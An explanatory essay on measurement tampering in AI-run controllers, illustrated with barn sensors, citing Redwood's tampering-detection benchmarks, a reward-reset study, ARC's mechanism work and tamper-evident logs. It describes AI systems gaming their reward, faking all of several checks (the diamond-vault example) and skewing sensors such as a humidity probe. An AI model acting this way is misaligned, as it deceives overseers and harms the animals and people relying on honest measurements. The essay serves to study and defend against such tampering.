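A held-out measure is no help if the system can interfere with it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements at once so that a result looks good when it is not. Additional sensors protect against this only if they fail independently. If a controller has an independent 10% chance of skewing each of three sensors' readings, it will skew all three 0.1% of the time. But if all three sensors hang beside the same air inlet, one stream of fresh air can skew them together, and the chance of skewing all three may be close to 10%.

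Even simple learning systems can fail to learn a task when they can alter their own reward signal. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), agents learned a small simulated task in all 20 runs when they could not reset an internal reward signal, but in only 4 of 20 when they could. A barn controller should therefore have no command that recalibrates or restarts the sensors used to score it.

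Researchers have also tried to detect tampering from what a model has learned. Roger and colleagues, at Redwood Research, built four text datasets. In one, short programs might remove a diamond from a vault, and three measurements check whether it is still there. A program can steal the diamond and make all three checks come out positive by leaving a decoy or altering the vault's report. The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements, then looked inside the models for signs that distinguish a real diamond from a faked one. They had trustworthy labels only for simple cases in which tampering could not occur. Similarly, a vet may be able to verify a few barns thoroughly but not thousands.

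One of their methods uses cases where the measurements disagree, which suggests that something interfered with one of them. It learns what such cases look like inside the model, then searches for the same signs where every measurement looks good. Methods of this kind beat simple alternatives on three of the four collections but fell short of a detector trained on the true answers. None of them helped much on the fourth, where the task is to tell whether a program that passes its tests is correct. That is the most realistic of the four tasks, so the methods are far from ready to protect patients or animals.

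ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains why the task might still be possible. Sensor readings normally agree because they reflect the same world, but tampered readings agree because something arranged them to. If a model represents these two causes differently, developers may be able to tell them apart, though it is an open question whether they can do so reliably.

Logs give auditors another way to catch interference. A useful log for a barn would record every change to the air, water and feed, every sensor reset, and every bird that leaves. The company should not be able to edit it afterwards. *ZK-SenseLM* (2025) describes a system for wireless sensors that attaches a cryptographic proof to each decision, tying it to a particular version of the model and a particular time. In simulated attacks, the system rejected every attempt to change a threshold, swap in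 an older model or resubmit an old record. But the proof cannot show that the original reading was true. If the controller has been blowing dry air over a humidity probe, the log will contain the wrong number, and an auditor will find the wet litter only by using another probe or checking the litter by hand.
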